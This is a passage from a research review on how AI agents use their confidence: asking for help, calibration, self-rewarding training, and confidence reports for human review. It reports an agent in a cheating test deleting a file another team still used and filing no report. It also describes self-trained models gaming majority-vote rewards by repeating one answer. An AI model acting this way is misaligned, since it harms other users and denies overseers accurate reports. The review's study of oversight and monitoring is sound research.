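An uncertain agent can also gather information. In the lodash example, the agent had 45% confidence in its patch because it did not know whether `_.sample()` returned three venues or one. With B = 10, L = 10 and c = 6, submitting the patch immediately is worth −1 and asking is worth 4. If the agent first runs one line to check, half the time it finds three venues, its confidence rises to 90%, and submitting is worth 8. The other half of the time it learns that the patch will fail, so it asks, which is worth 4. Checking first is therefore worth 6 on average, minus a tiny amount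 for the effort of running the line.

Checking works here because running the line does no harm. But with some actions, the consequences become clear only when it is too late to undo them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent faces two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell them apart beforehand, so it cannot explore safely, and if it avoids everything unfamiliar, it cannot act. It needs outside information, such as advice from someone who knows which action is safe.

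### Robots that respond to their own uncertainty

An early system of this kind responded to low confidence in a way designed for one particular weakness. In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) flew a drone through dense forest on a light tether. Its vision software used a single forward camera to estimate which flight paths would hit something. On training flights, a pair of stereo cameras provided more reliable estimates. A neural network learned to predict, from the camera images and the motion between them, when the vision software would misjudge the paths.

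If the predicted chance of failure exceeded 0.5, the drone stopped following its plan and moved sideways, up or down for three seconds at a time until the prediction improved. Sudden rotation and bad lighting often confused the vision software, so the drone moved without rotating and tried several directions to find better light. These movements both protected the drone and helped it gather better information. But Daftry and colleagues designed them by hand for a few known kinds of failure. The failure predictor also examined only the images, not the vision software, so it had no privileged access in the sense discussed earlier.

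Robots that plan with language models can ask a person instead. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a system called KnowNo that asks when more than one action remains plausible:

1. A language model lists four possible next actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The robot keeps every option above a cutoff, which conformal prediction sets using 400 labelled examples.
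4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the cutoff is 0.15 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, the robot asks which one the person means. If the plastic bowl gets 0.90 and no other option reaches 0.15, the robot puts the plastic bowl in the microwave without asking.

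For tasks with several steps, the developers calibrate on whole sequences and score each one by the lowest probability the correct action had at any step. The guarantee then covers the whole task, even if errors at different steps are not independent.

The table shows results with real robots. One sorted toy food according to a person's partly hidden preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. The other handled objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. Simple Set is a baseline that adds options in order of probability until their combined probability passes a set level. The researchers adjusted it to choose correct plans as often as KnowNo.

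| Task and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting food, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting food, never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo asked less often than Simple Set for about the same success. It still asked at least one question in 92% of the food-sorting trials, though some questions were unavoidable because many of the tasks were ambiguous. In the kitchen, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan and not the robot's ability to carry it out. The guarantee also assumes that the model is given a correct text description of the scene and that people answer accurately.

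A poor confidence signal makes KnowNo ask more questions without causing more failures. When Ren and colleagues switched the kitchen planner to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the options labelled D and E, the planner still chose correct plans 87% of the time but asked for help in 86% of cases, up from 67%. This is useful in a safety system, as long as people keep answering. However, KnowNo ignores how harmful each mistake would be, so it counts microwaving a metal bowl the same as fetching the wrong drink.

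### Needless and missing questions

A robot's help rate, the share of tasks on which it asks for help, shows little about whether it asks on the right ones. Suppose 50 of 100 requests are ambiguous. A robot that asks about only those 50 has the same help rate as one that asks about only the 50 clear requests and guesses at the ambiguous ones.

*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) defines separate measures for different mistakes. The overask rate is the share of unambiguous tasks on which the robot is uncertain. The overstep rate is the share of the robot's certain decisions that are wrong, and the unsafe rate is how often it is certain about an unsafe action. The paper also counts bad questions, which KnowNo's measures can miss. If someone asks for a soda and the robot offers a choice of Coke, Sprite or an apple, KnowNo's measures count this as a success because the list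 includes the drink the person wanted.

Their method has the language model reason about ambiguity and safety before it assigns probabilities. A person first marks the acceptable actions in example tasks, and the model explains why they are acceptable. When the robot gets a new instruction, it retrieves the three most similar examples and uses them as a guide. In one type of test, the instruction seems ambiguous until the robot considers safety. For example, a robot told to microwave something in "the bowl" may see one plastic bowl and one metal bowl. It doesn't need to ask which to use if it recognizes that the metal bowl is unsafe in a microwave.

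Liang and colleagues found that combining these explanations with conformal prediction reduced needless questions while keeping the statistical guarantee. The explanations help because they raise the probability of the correct action, so the cutoff can be higher and fewer wrong options stay on the list.

### Choosing a strategy by predicted success

An agent that expects to fail can also look for a better plan. In *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)*, Valiente and Pilly (2024) trained agents to predict their success at unfamiliar tasks and use those predictions to choose their actions.

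In one version, a simulated robot arm practised ten tasks, such as opening a drawer, and then had 20 attempts at each of ten new ones. It used Dreamer-v3, a reinforcement-learning system that learns a model of its environment and trains inside it. Valiente and Pilly added a component that predicts whether the arm will complete the task and how soon. Before each action, the agent imagines ten steps ahead and adjusts its internal description of the situation to raise predicted success. Its ordinary policy then chooses the action based on the adjusted description.

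MUSE solved seven of the ten new tasks, while ordinary Dreamer-v3 solved none. MUSE's success predictions had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.63 for Dreamer-v3's reward estimates. Dreamer-v3's figure is hard to interpret because an AUROC requires both successes and failures. MUSE's figure pools steps from all ten tasks, so it may partly reflect the agent's ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones.

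Another version uses a language model in ALFWorld, the text game about household chores. At each step the model writes five possible continuations, a small network estimates each one's chance of success, and the agent takes the first action of the one with the highest estimate. In one example, after the agent had just found a bowl, the network gave a plan to wash it a 0.87 chance of success and two plans to pick it up again about 0.63 each.

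| Agent | Success before practice on the new task | Success after five practice attempts |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct (reasons, then acts) | 35% | 35% |
| Reflexion (also writes notes on past attempts) | 45% | 51% |
| MUSE | 84% | 90% |

These gains probably don't all come from predicting success. Valiente and Pilly also trained MUSE's language model on successful attempts, while the two baselines relied on prompting. Before practice on the new tasks, MUSE's predictions had an AUROC of only 0.66, yet it already succeeded 84% of the time. After five practice attempts, the AUROC rose to 0.93, but the success rate rose by only six points. Comparing MUSE with the same trained model choosing among its plans at random would show how much the predictions contribute.

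Choosing the plan with the highest score also tends to produce overconfidence. Suppose five plans each have a 50% chance of success, and the agent's estimates are right on average but typically off by 10 percentage points. The highest estimate will average about 62%, because the agent tends to choose the plan it has overestimated most. An agent that chooses plans and decides whether to ask should therefore recalibrate its confidence on the plans it chooses.

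MUSE chooses the best of five plans even if all of them are likely to fail, because it has no option to ask for help or stop. The MUSE paper describes it as vetoing potentially catastrophic solutions, but it was tested in simulators where it could fail and try again.

### What asking for help can guarantee

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) analyzes a theoretical model in which an agent faces a long series of situations. In each, the agent can act or ask a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some chance of causing a catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, and the agent never sees these chances. The agent aims to avoid catastrophe over the whole series nearly as well as the mentor would, while asking in a shrinking share of situations.

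They first prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. Suppose, for example, that a million situations fall at random along a line with 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. Which action is safe varies at random from section to section. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. Elsewhere it guesses, and takes the risky action about 450,000 times. Together, these risks leave it about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, although the mentor would certainly avoid it.

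The positive result needs several assumptions:

- **Similar situations call for similar actions.** If the mentor's action is safe in one situation, the extra risk of using it in another grows at most in proportion to the distance between them.
- **The mentor's behaviour is learnable.** It belongs to a known family of policies that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless.
- **The agent can recognize unfamiliarity.** It can measure how far its current situation is from earlier ones in which it asked for help.

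The agent learns to imitate the mentor, partly by asking at random times. Before it acts, it checks whether the mentor has recommended the same action in a nearby situation. If not, it asks. Learning limits the number of mistakes, and the check limits the risk of each one. Plaut and colleagues prove that as the series of situations gets longer, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe over the whole series approaches zero, and so does the share of situations in which it asks.

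The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn rewards, in environments where some actions have permanent effects. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place but makes separate choices. In the Heaven or Hell problem, an agent that ends up in Hell therefore does worse than a mentor who went to Heaven. Some earlier theories would count that agent as performing perfectly, because they judge an agent only on the situations it reaches, and every action in Hell is equally bad.

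The guaranteed decline in how often the agent asks questions can be extremely slow. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the number of questions over T steps grows roughly as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Leaving out constant factors, over a million steps the bound allows questions on 3% of steps when n is 1, 53% when n is 10 and 93% when n is 100. When n is 10, cutting that rate by a factor of ten requires 10²² times as many steps. These are worst-case limits, and Plaut and colleagues expect that starting the agent with existing data could improve them considerably.

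The agent also has to be stricter on longer missions, because it has more chances to cause a catastrophe and so can accept less risk each time. When n is 1, a situation counts as "nearby" within a distance of 0.01 over 10,000 steps but 0.001 over a million, up to a choice of units.

They state that the algorithm is not ready for practical use because it assumes perfect measurement of distances, which is like assuming a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so if the mentor would cause a catastrophe, the agent may cause one too. The 2024 paper suggests that it may be best to avoid applications that have no reliably safe mentor.

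### Asking after the mistake

An agent may also fail to notice the one unfamiliar thing that matters. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere.

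The researchers let the agent hand any step to an expert, another agent trained on levels with moved coins. On 1,000 levels, they tested five confidence signals based on the agent's action probabilities, including entropy and the probability of the most likely action. For each signal, they plotted average reward against the share of steps on which the agent asked for help. Like a risk-coverage curve, the plot lets readers compare signals at equal amounts of help.

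Asking for help based on any of the five signals worked better than never asking, but asking at random worked much better for the same amount of help. The confidence-based agents mostly asked at the far right wall, after they had missed the coin, and rarely when they came across the coin. Random requests were spread over the whole level, so the expert could often step in before the agent made its mistake.

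The agent was also about as confident in the changed levels as in training. The researchers set each threshold from training data, for example at the value that the agent's confidence fell below on 20% of training steps. In the changed levels, its confidence fell below that threshold on close to 20% of steps. The agent was still good at running right, and its confidence reflected this.

An anomaly detector, which flags inputs unlike those in training, did better. When it used the agent's internal representation of the screen, it roughly matched random asking, but its requests were not detectably related to the coin.

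To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the changed levels to decide when to ask. Such training would not be possible in a real deployment, but it shows what information the screen and the agent's internal representation each contain. The controller given the screen asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The controller given only the internal representation asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin visible and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. Both did better than asking at random, so well-timed requests can help a lot.

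These results suggest that the agent did not represent the coin at all, because it could get every reward in training by running right. If it did not represent the coin, no confidence signal computed from its internal state could have warned it about the coin. An agent like this needs a monitor that observes the environment separately, or training that encourages it to represent more than its immediate reward requires.

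### How often deployed agents stop to ask

Evidence from real use comes mainly from coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On those complex tasks, it asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to a blog post about the study from Cosmic JS, a software company.

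The study also used Claude to classify why the agent stopped. The most common reasons were:

| Reason for stopping | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Nearly half of these stops concerned what the user wanted, not doubt about whether an attempt would succeed. An agent may also stop because it lacks a password, even if it is quite certain how it would proceed with one. The number of questions an agent asks therefore doesn't directly measure how it uses its confidence.

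Claude sensibly asks questions more often on complex tasks, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty. But Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, so Claude could be responding to visible complexity without estimating its own chance of success. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the numbers.

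The study does not measure how often the agent asked unnecessarily or acted when it should have asked. Measuring this would require someone to judge which tasks needed a question. People's interruptions give a rough clue about when the agent should have asked. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and the agent could have asked first in some of those cases.

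Evidence that handing tasks to a person improves results is weaker. Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, added a monitor that hands over a task when an agent repeats itself, takes too long or meets a task that seems too complex. Success rose from 76% to 84%. But the monitor handed over only three of 517 tasks, and only one of those succeeded, so handovers can't explain the improvement. The average run took about a ten-thousandth of a second, which is far too short for a language model to work on a task or for a person to help.

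An agent's questions are most valuable before actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic examined almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built, and judged 0.8% of them (about 8,000) irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The study can't show how often agents asked before taking irreversible actions, because its data on questions came from Claude Code and its data on irreversible actions came from customers' agents.

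## Using confidence to decide what to learn

An agent that keeps learning after deployment can also use its confidence to decide what to learn. A household robot that often fails to open drawers could practise on drawers until its success rate stops rising. Its confidence guides what it practises, but it succeeds only if the drawer opens. Training that rewards confidence itself would instead let the robot score better by becoming surer that it can open drawers, whether or not it can.

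The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models. Some methods use entropy to choose which tokens or questions to focus on but judge correctness with a separate signal, while others use certainty as the reward.

### Setting the trace parameter

A temporal-difference learner can rely on its own next prediction, which may be wrong, or on observed rewards, which may be noisy. The trace parameter λ sets the balance, from 0 (prediction) to 1 (rewards). *A Greedy Approach to Adapting the Trace Parameter for Temporal Difference Learning* (White and White, 2016) derives a way to set λ separately for each state.

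Let e be the error in the next state's prediction and v the variance of the return from that state. Leaving out terms that λ does not affect, the expected squared error of the learning target is

(1 − λ)²e² + λ²v

which is lowest at

λ = e² / (v + e²)

With e = 2 and v = 12, λ is 4/16 = 0.25 and the expected squared error is 3. Relying only on the prediction would give 4, and relying only on observed rewards would give 12.

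The agent doesn't know e, so it estimates e by comparing its prediction with that of a second learner that uses only observed rewards. A third learner estimates the variance. White and White tested the rule on simulated rings of 10 to 50 states. The rule did best with exact values for the error and variance, and usually did worse when the agent had to estimate them. Fixed values of λ worked well in some settings and badly in others. Where two states looked identical to the agent, so that it could not predict both accurately, the rule chose a higher λ.

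### Learning progress and noise

An agent can also use its confidence to decide where to gather experience. If it goes wherever its errors are largest, it may get stuck on noise, as did the agent that Ady and Pilarski rewarded for large errors. An agent that instead seeks learning progress, the rate at which its errors fall, should avoid this, because practice does not reduce errors on pure noise.

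*Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) compared 15 intrinsic rewards. In the simplest test, an agent repeatedly chose one of four numbers to observe and updated its prediction of that number's average. Two numbers were noisy with a fixed average, one was constant and one drifted. The agent should have spent most of its time observing the drifting number, because it always had something new to learn there.

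Rewarding the agent for reducing its error did not achieve this. The agent chose almost evenly or favoured the noisy numbers. An agent that tracks a drifting number well keeps learning, but its error stays about the same, so there is no reduction to reward. White's surprise measure, which had worked on a robot carrying a load, had similar problems here.

The best reward was weight change, the amount by which each observation changed the prediction. It equals the step size times the absolute error, so it works only if each predictor sets its own step size. Linke and colleagues used the Autostep algorithm, which raises the step size when successive errors have the same sign and lowers it towards zero when a number is unpredictable.

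The noise in the test had a variance of 1, and the drifting number moved at each time step by a random amount with a variance of 0.1. If each predictor observed its number at every time step and learned with a fixed step size of 0.1, the average weight change would be about 0.08 for noise and 0.06 for drift, so the agent would prefer the noise. If the step size fell to 0.001 for noise and rose to 1 for drift, the changes would be about 0.001 and 0.25, so the agent would prefer the drifting number.

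With Autostep, the agent rewarded for weight change chose the drifting number. A third of the way through a second test, the researchers rearranged the numbers so that two drifted, and the agent switched to those two. It also had the lowest error in a test with eight numbers. Autostep reduced error with every reward the researchers tried, so part of the benefit came from better control of learning speed. An agent in the world would also have to handle changing states and transfer of learning between predictions, which the tests did not include.

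### Predicting progress on thousands of goals

Learning progress is a good guide to what to practice when an agent can eventually master the skills, because progress stops once a skill is learned. But an agent with thousands of possible goals can't keep retesting itself on each one. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained a language-model agent to estimate its progress on goals it had rarely or never tried.

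The experiments used a text game called Little-Zoo, in which the agent picks up objects, waters plants and feeds animals. In a set of 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible, such as growing a lion when there was no water for the plants its prey eats. Only 0.1% involved growing carnivores, so an agent that picked goals at random would try these about 500 times in 500,000 attempts.

MAGELLAN works in four steps:

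1. A language model reads the goal, and a small network uses its activations to estimate the agent's chance of success.
2. After each attempt, training adjusts the estimate towards the real outcome.
3. The system keeps earlier versions of the estimator and measures progress as the absolute difference between the current estimate and an older one.
4. The agent chooses goals in proportion to estimated progress, with some random choices.

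If the estimate for a goal rises from 0.2 to 0.5, its progress is 0.3. An impossible goal stays at 0, a mastered one at 1 and a coin toss at 0.5, so all three have zero progress. Because progress is the absolute difference, the agent also returns to skills it is forgetting.

The agent used Flan-T5, a small model with 248 million parameters, and the researchers trained it eight times with each method. Among the methods that didn't use expert-defined groups of goals, only MAGELLAN reached 90% success on every type of possible goal. A version with expert-defined groups learned faster, partly because it could set aside all the impossible goals together.

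The table shows the average gap between estimated and actual success on goals that the agent had not practised.

| Type of goal | Share of all goals | MAGELLAN | Separate record for each goal | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 16% | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 3.2% | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.7% | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

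The method with separate records assumes a success rate of 0 for any new goal. Its estimates for carnivores were perfect only because the agent it trained never learned to grow them. MAGELLAN's larger error on carnivores shows that its estimates were less reliable for the rarest and hardest goals.

When the researchers replaced all the goals while the agent was learning about carnivores, MAGELLAN recognized the similar new goals and continued. When the agent was making no progress on anything, MAGELLAN had nothing to guide it, and the expert groups found new skills faster.

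### Training that lowers entropy

Entropy minimization trains a model to be more certain of its own predictions, so unlike MAGELLAN, it doesn't need the game to report whether each attempt succeeded.

Tent, introduced by Wang and colleagues in 2020, adapts image classifiers after deployment. For each batch of unlabelled images, it adjusts the scale and shift settings in the network's normalization layers to reduce the entropy of the predictions, making them more confident. This can help a classifier handle fog or blur if most of its preferred labels are still right. But in 2023, Press and colleagues ran longer tests and found that all but one of the leading methods for adapting at test time eventually became less accurate than a model that never adapted.

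A model with only two possible answers, A and B, shows how this can go wrong. Let z be the logit, or log-odds, of A, so that its probability is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The entropy is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Its slope with respect to p is −ln(p/(1 − p)), which equals −z. The probability p changes with z at a rate of p(1 − p), so

dH/dz = −z p(1 − p)

Gradient descent moves z in the opposite direction to this slope, so z rises further if it is positive (A is ahead) and falls further if it is negative (B is ahead), regardless of which answer is correct.

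Suppose A is wrong and the model gives it a probability of 60%. Then z is 0.405 and the slope is −0.405 × 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.097. With a step size of 1, one update raises z to 0.503 and the probability of the wrong answer to 62.3%. After ten updates, that probability reaches 90%. Entropy has fallen from 0.67 to 0.33, but the Brier score has worsened from 0.36 to 0.81.

The same updates help when the favoured answer is right. Suppose a model answers 100 such questions, favours the right answer on 70 of them and always gives its favoured answer a probability of 60%. If it answers by sampling, it gets 70 × 0.6 + 30 × 0.4 = 54 right on average. Raising the probability of every favoured answer to 90% increases this to 66, and raising it to 100% would give the maximum of 70. But the model goes from underconfident at 60% to overconfident at 90%, because its favoured answers are still right only 70%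 of the time.

### Rewards for certainty and agreement

Two recent methods apply similar ideas to language models. Intuitor, by Zhao and colleagues, rewards a model for "self-certainty", which *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes as a measure of how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), by Zuo and colleagues, has the model answer each question many times and gives a reward of 1 to every response that matches the most common answer.

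In the two-answer case with many samples, the majority reward raises z at a rate of p(1 − p) while A is the more likely answer. If A is wrong, rewarding the true answer would lower z at the same rate. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that training on a majority reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, even if that answer is wrong.

Despite this, early gains can be large. TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, single answers were on average more accurate than the majority answers had been before. Reinforcing the most common answer to each question could not do this on its own, so training on some questions must have improved the answers to others.

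*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) reports both effects. The researchers trained a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for low entropy. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference. They then trained it separately on six problems where the rewarded answers were mostly wrong, and each time it learned to solve two other problems.

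*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by looking at whole batches of questions. Each update combines many questions and changes weights they all share. In their measurements, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output. Correct labels tend to push the weights in a common direction, while wrong majority labels push in unrelated directions that largely cancel. If 30 wrong labels each add an error of size 1 in unrelated directions, the total error is about √30, or 5.5, compared with 30 if they all point the same way.

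To test this, Wilson and colleagues changed some of the correct labels. The table gives the cosine between the expected update from the altered set of labels and the one from the correct labels, where 1 means the same direction.

| Share of labels changed | Chosen at random | Chosen by response length |
|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| about 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| about 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

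Values above 1 come from estimation error. Wrong labels chosen at random hardly changed the direction of the update. When the same share of labels was wrong but the errors followed a rule based on length, they reinforced one another and eventually reversed the update. Real majority votes behaved like the random case and scored 1.00. Intuitor's reward scored 0.90 because it favours confident responses on every question.

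Correct labels still gave better results. After 20 training steps, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answers on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority rewards and to 84.5% with correct labels.

### How the gains collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, rewarding answers that matched the model's own most common answer. Peak accuracy on other tests was about double the original model's. For two of the training sets, it roughly matched the accuracy reached by training with correct answers. For the third and hardest, DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the reward jumped.

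The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Identical answers always agree, so they earn the maximum reward. Every question also shares this error, so larger batches cannot average it away. Wilson and colleagues found a slight common direction in the errors across nine early training steps, so the errors may add up over longer runs even if they mostly cancel within each batch.

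He and colleagues tested five rewards for certainty or agreement, and all of them eventually led to worse results. Even with the most stable settings they could find, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The failures differed:

- Rewarding the product of token probabilities led to very short responses.
- Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition.
- Self-certainty and majority voting declined more gradually.

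*Co-rewarding* (2025) found that a collapse under certainty or entropy rewards also hurt performance on tasks outside mathematics, because the model concentrated its probability on very few tokens. Performance on those tasks stayed about the same after a collapse under majority voting, because the model had mainly learned to end otherwise structured reasoning with a consistent wrong answer.

How long the gains last depends on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a model specialized in mathematics remained stable under majority rewards, and it still collapsed after about 200 steps when rewarded for self-certainty.

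### Safeguards and their limits

One safeguard is to filter the training questions. Shafayat and colleagues kept the one-third of DAPO's questions on which the model's answers agreed most, a filter that requires no labels. Training continued for three passes through the data without collapse and matched the results of training with correct answers on the full set. But this filter also keeps questions the model confidently gets wrong. A study by He and colleagues trained a model on 32 questions chosen because its majority answer was wrong and fairly common. The model became consistently wrong on those questions, although its accuracy on other tests improved.

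Limiting the amount of new material also helps prevent collapse. In the same study, training on up to 128 questions stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. With a small set, the model soon gives the same answer to a question every time. All its responses then earn the same reward, so there is nothing left to reinforce and learning stops. This protects accuracy elsewhere, but agreement among answers is no longer a useful confidence signal on those questions, because the answers agree whether they are right or wrong.

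Developers can also undo the updates. Press and colleagues found that periodically resetting an image classifier to its original state worked at least as well as more elaborate adaptation methods. A reset removes accumulated errors, but it also discards anything useful the model has learned.

A trusted earlier copy of the model can supply the labels. When Shafayat and colleagues took majority answers from the original model instead of the one in training, performance was similar and training was more stable. The model could no longer raise its reward by changing the labels, but it could still learn the original model's mistakes. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model gave much less of the improvement that correct labels would, even though they were nearly as accurate as fresh majority votes.

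A small set of outside labels can show when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO, about 174 questions with known answers, and stopped when accuracy on them peaked. At that point, accuracy on the other tests was close to its best. With so few questions, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so this check can catch a collapse but may miss a slow decline. It also covers only the kinds of question in the labelled set.

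When a program can check the result, the reward can come from outside the model. He et al. point to compilers, simulators and proof checkers, which do not become less reliable as the model changes. A coding agent could learn this way from running `_.sample()`, although passing a test would show only that the code does what the test checks.

Finally, developers can keep the confidence monitor out of the training objective. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the majority reward was 9 percentage points higher than the model's accuracy before training. Training on that reward widened the gap to 15 points. When they trained the model on correct answers instead, the gap stayed between 9 and 10 points, so agreement remained about as informative as before.

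MAGELLAN keeps its monitor, a success estimator, separate by training it on outcomes and never rewarding the agent for a high estimate. The agent and estimator start from the same language model but have separate trainable weights, which Gaven and colleagues found more stable than sharing them. Separate estimators can still lose accuracy, as Ren and colleagues' did when further training changed the agent. MAGELLAN's estimator can adjust to such changes because it continues to learn from the results of new attempts.

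## What confidence reports offer human overseers

The person or team overseeing a busy agent can't check everything it does. Confidence reports help by pointing to the actions most likely to fail. They don't show why the agent chose those actions or whether its aim is acceptable, and an agent can be rightly confident that a harmful plan will succeed.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent in the security firm Gray Swan's tests of how often agents cheat. The agent had to free up space in a store of build files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and filed no report. If someone had asked it beforehand how likely the deletion was to free the space, it could have honestly answered "almost certain". Asking how likely the other teams were to accept the deletion would have been more useful.

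### Spending a limited review budget

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 20 of them are bad, and a reviewer has time to check 50. Checking at random finds one bad action on average, and 35% of the time it finds none. The reviewer could instead check the 50 actions in which the agent had the least confidence. The table shows how many bad actions this would find on average, if confidence follows one bell curve for good actions and another of equal width for bad ones.

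| AUROC of the agent's confidence | Bad actions found | Bad actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (chance level) | 1 | 19 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 18 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 15 |
| 0.90 | 11 | 9 |

A good ranking helps the reviewer find far more bad actions in the same time, but the unchecked actions can still be unsafe. Even with an AUROC of 0.90, the reviewer would have to check about 310 actions to find 18 of the 20 bad ones.

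Calibration helps the reviewer decide how many actions to check. If the agent is calibrated, adding up its stated chances of failure gives the expected number of failures. A calibrated agent that gives each of 1,000 actions a 98% chance of success should fail about 20 times. If it overconfidently reported 99.9% for the same actions, the reviewer would expect only one failure.

The ranking also has to reflect whatever makes an action bad. Suppose eight of the 20 bad actions do exactly what the agent expected but cause harm, like the deleted file, and the agent is as confident in them as in its good actions. With a ranking that has an AUROC of 0.90 for the other 12, a reviewer would find about seven bad actions instead of 11, and would usually miss all eight harmful ones. Reviewers should therefore reserve some checks for actions with serious consequences, such as deletions, and some for actions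 chosen at random.

In a long task, an overseer also needs to know where things started to go wrong. Mao (2026), in *When Does an Agent Know It Is Lost?*, proposes tracking confidence by type of step, which might show that it drops whenever an agent moves from searching to writing up its results. The proposed score carries confidence forward from one step to the next:

new score = δ × confidence in this step + (1 − δ) × previous score × γ

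Here δ is the weight given to the current step, and γ is the probability the agent had assigned to the kind of result its last tool call returned. Suppose δ is 0.4, the previous score is 0.8 and the agent is 90% confident in the current step. If its last search succeeded, which it had thought 90% likely, the new score is 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.9 = 0.79. If the search failed, which it had thought only 10% likely, the score is 0.41. The drop would point an overseer to the failed search. Mao's proposal does not include a test of whether this helps overseers.

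### How people interpret a model's confidence

A model can estimate its accuracy well without conveying that estimate to readers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between a model's confidence and readers' confidence in its answers, in experiments with 301 people. Participants read a question, a model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. They did not see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities.

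| Model and type of question | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

In the review example, that is roughly the difference between finding five bad actions and finding two. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right.

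In a second experiment, the models' explanations began with a statement of confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure"). Readers adjusted their estimates in the right direction. They also trusted longer explanations more, although length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's actual confidence. Participants' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. When participants rejected its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The models are old, and the researchers chose questions to cover a wide range of confidence, so these gaps may be larger or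 smaller for current systems.

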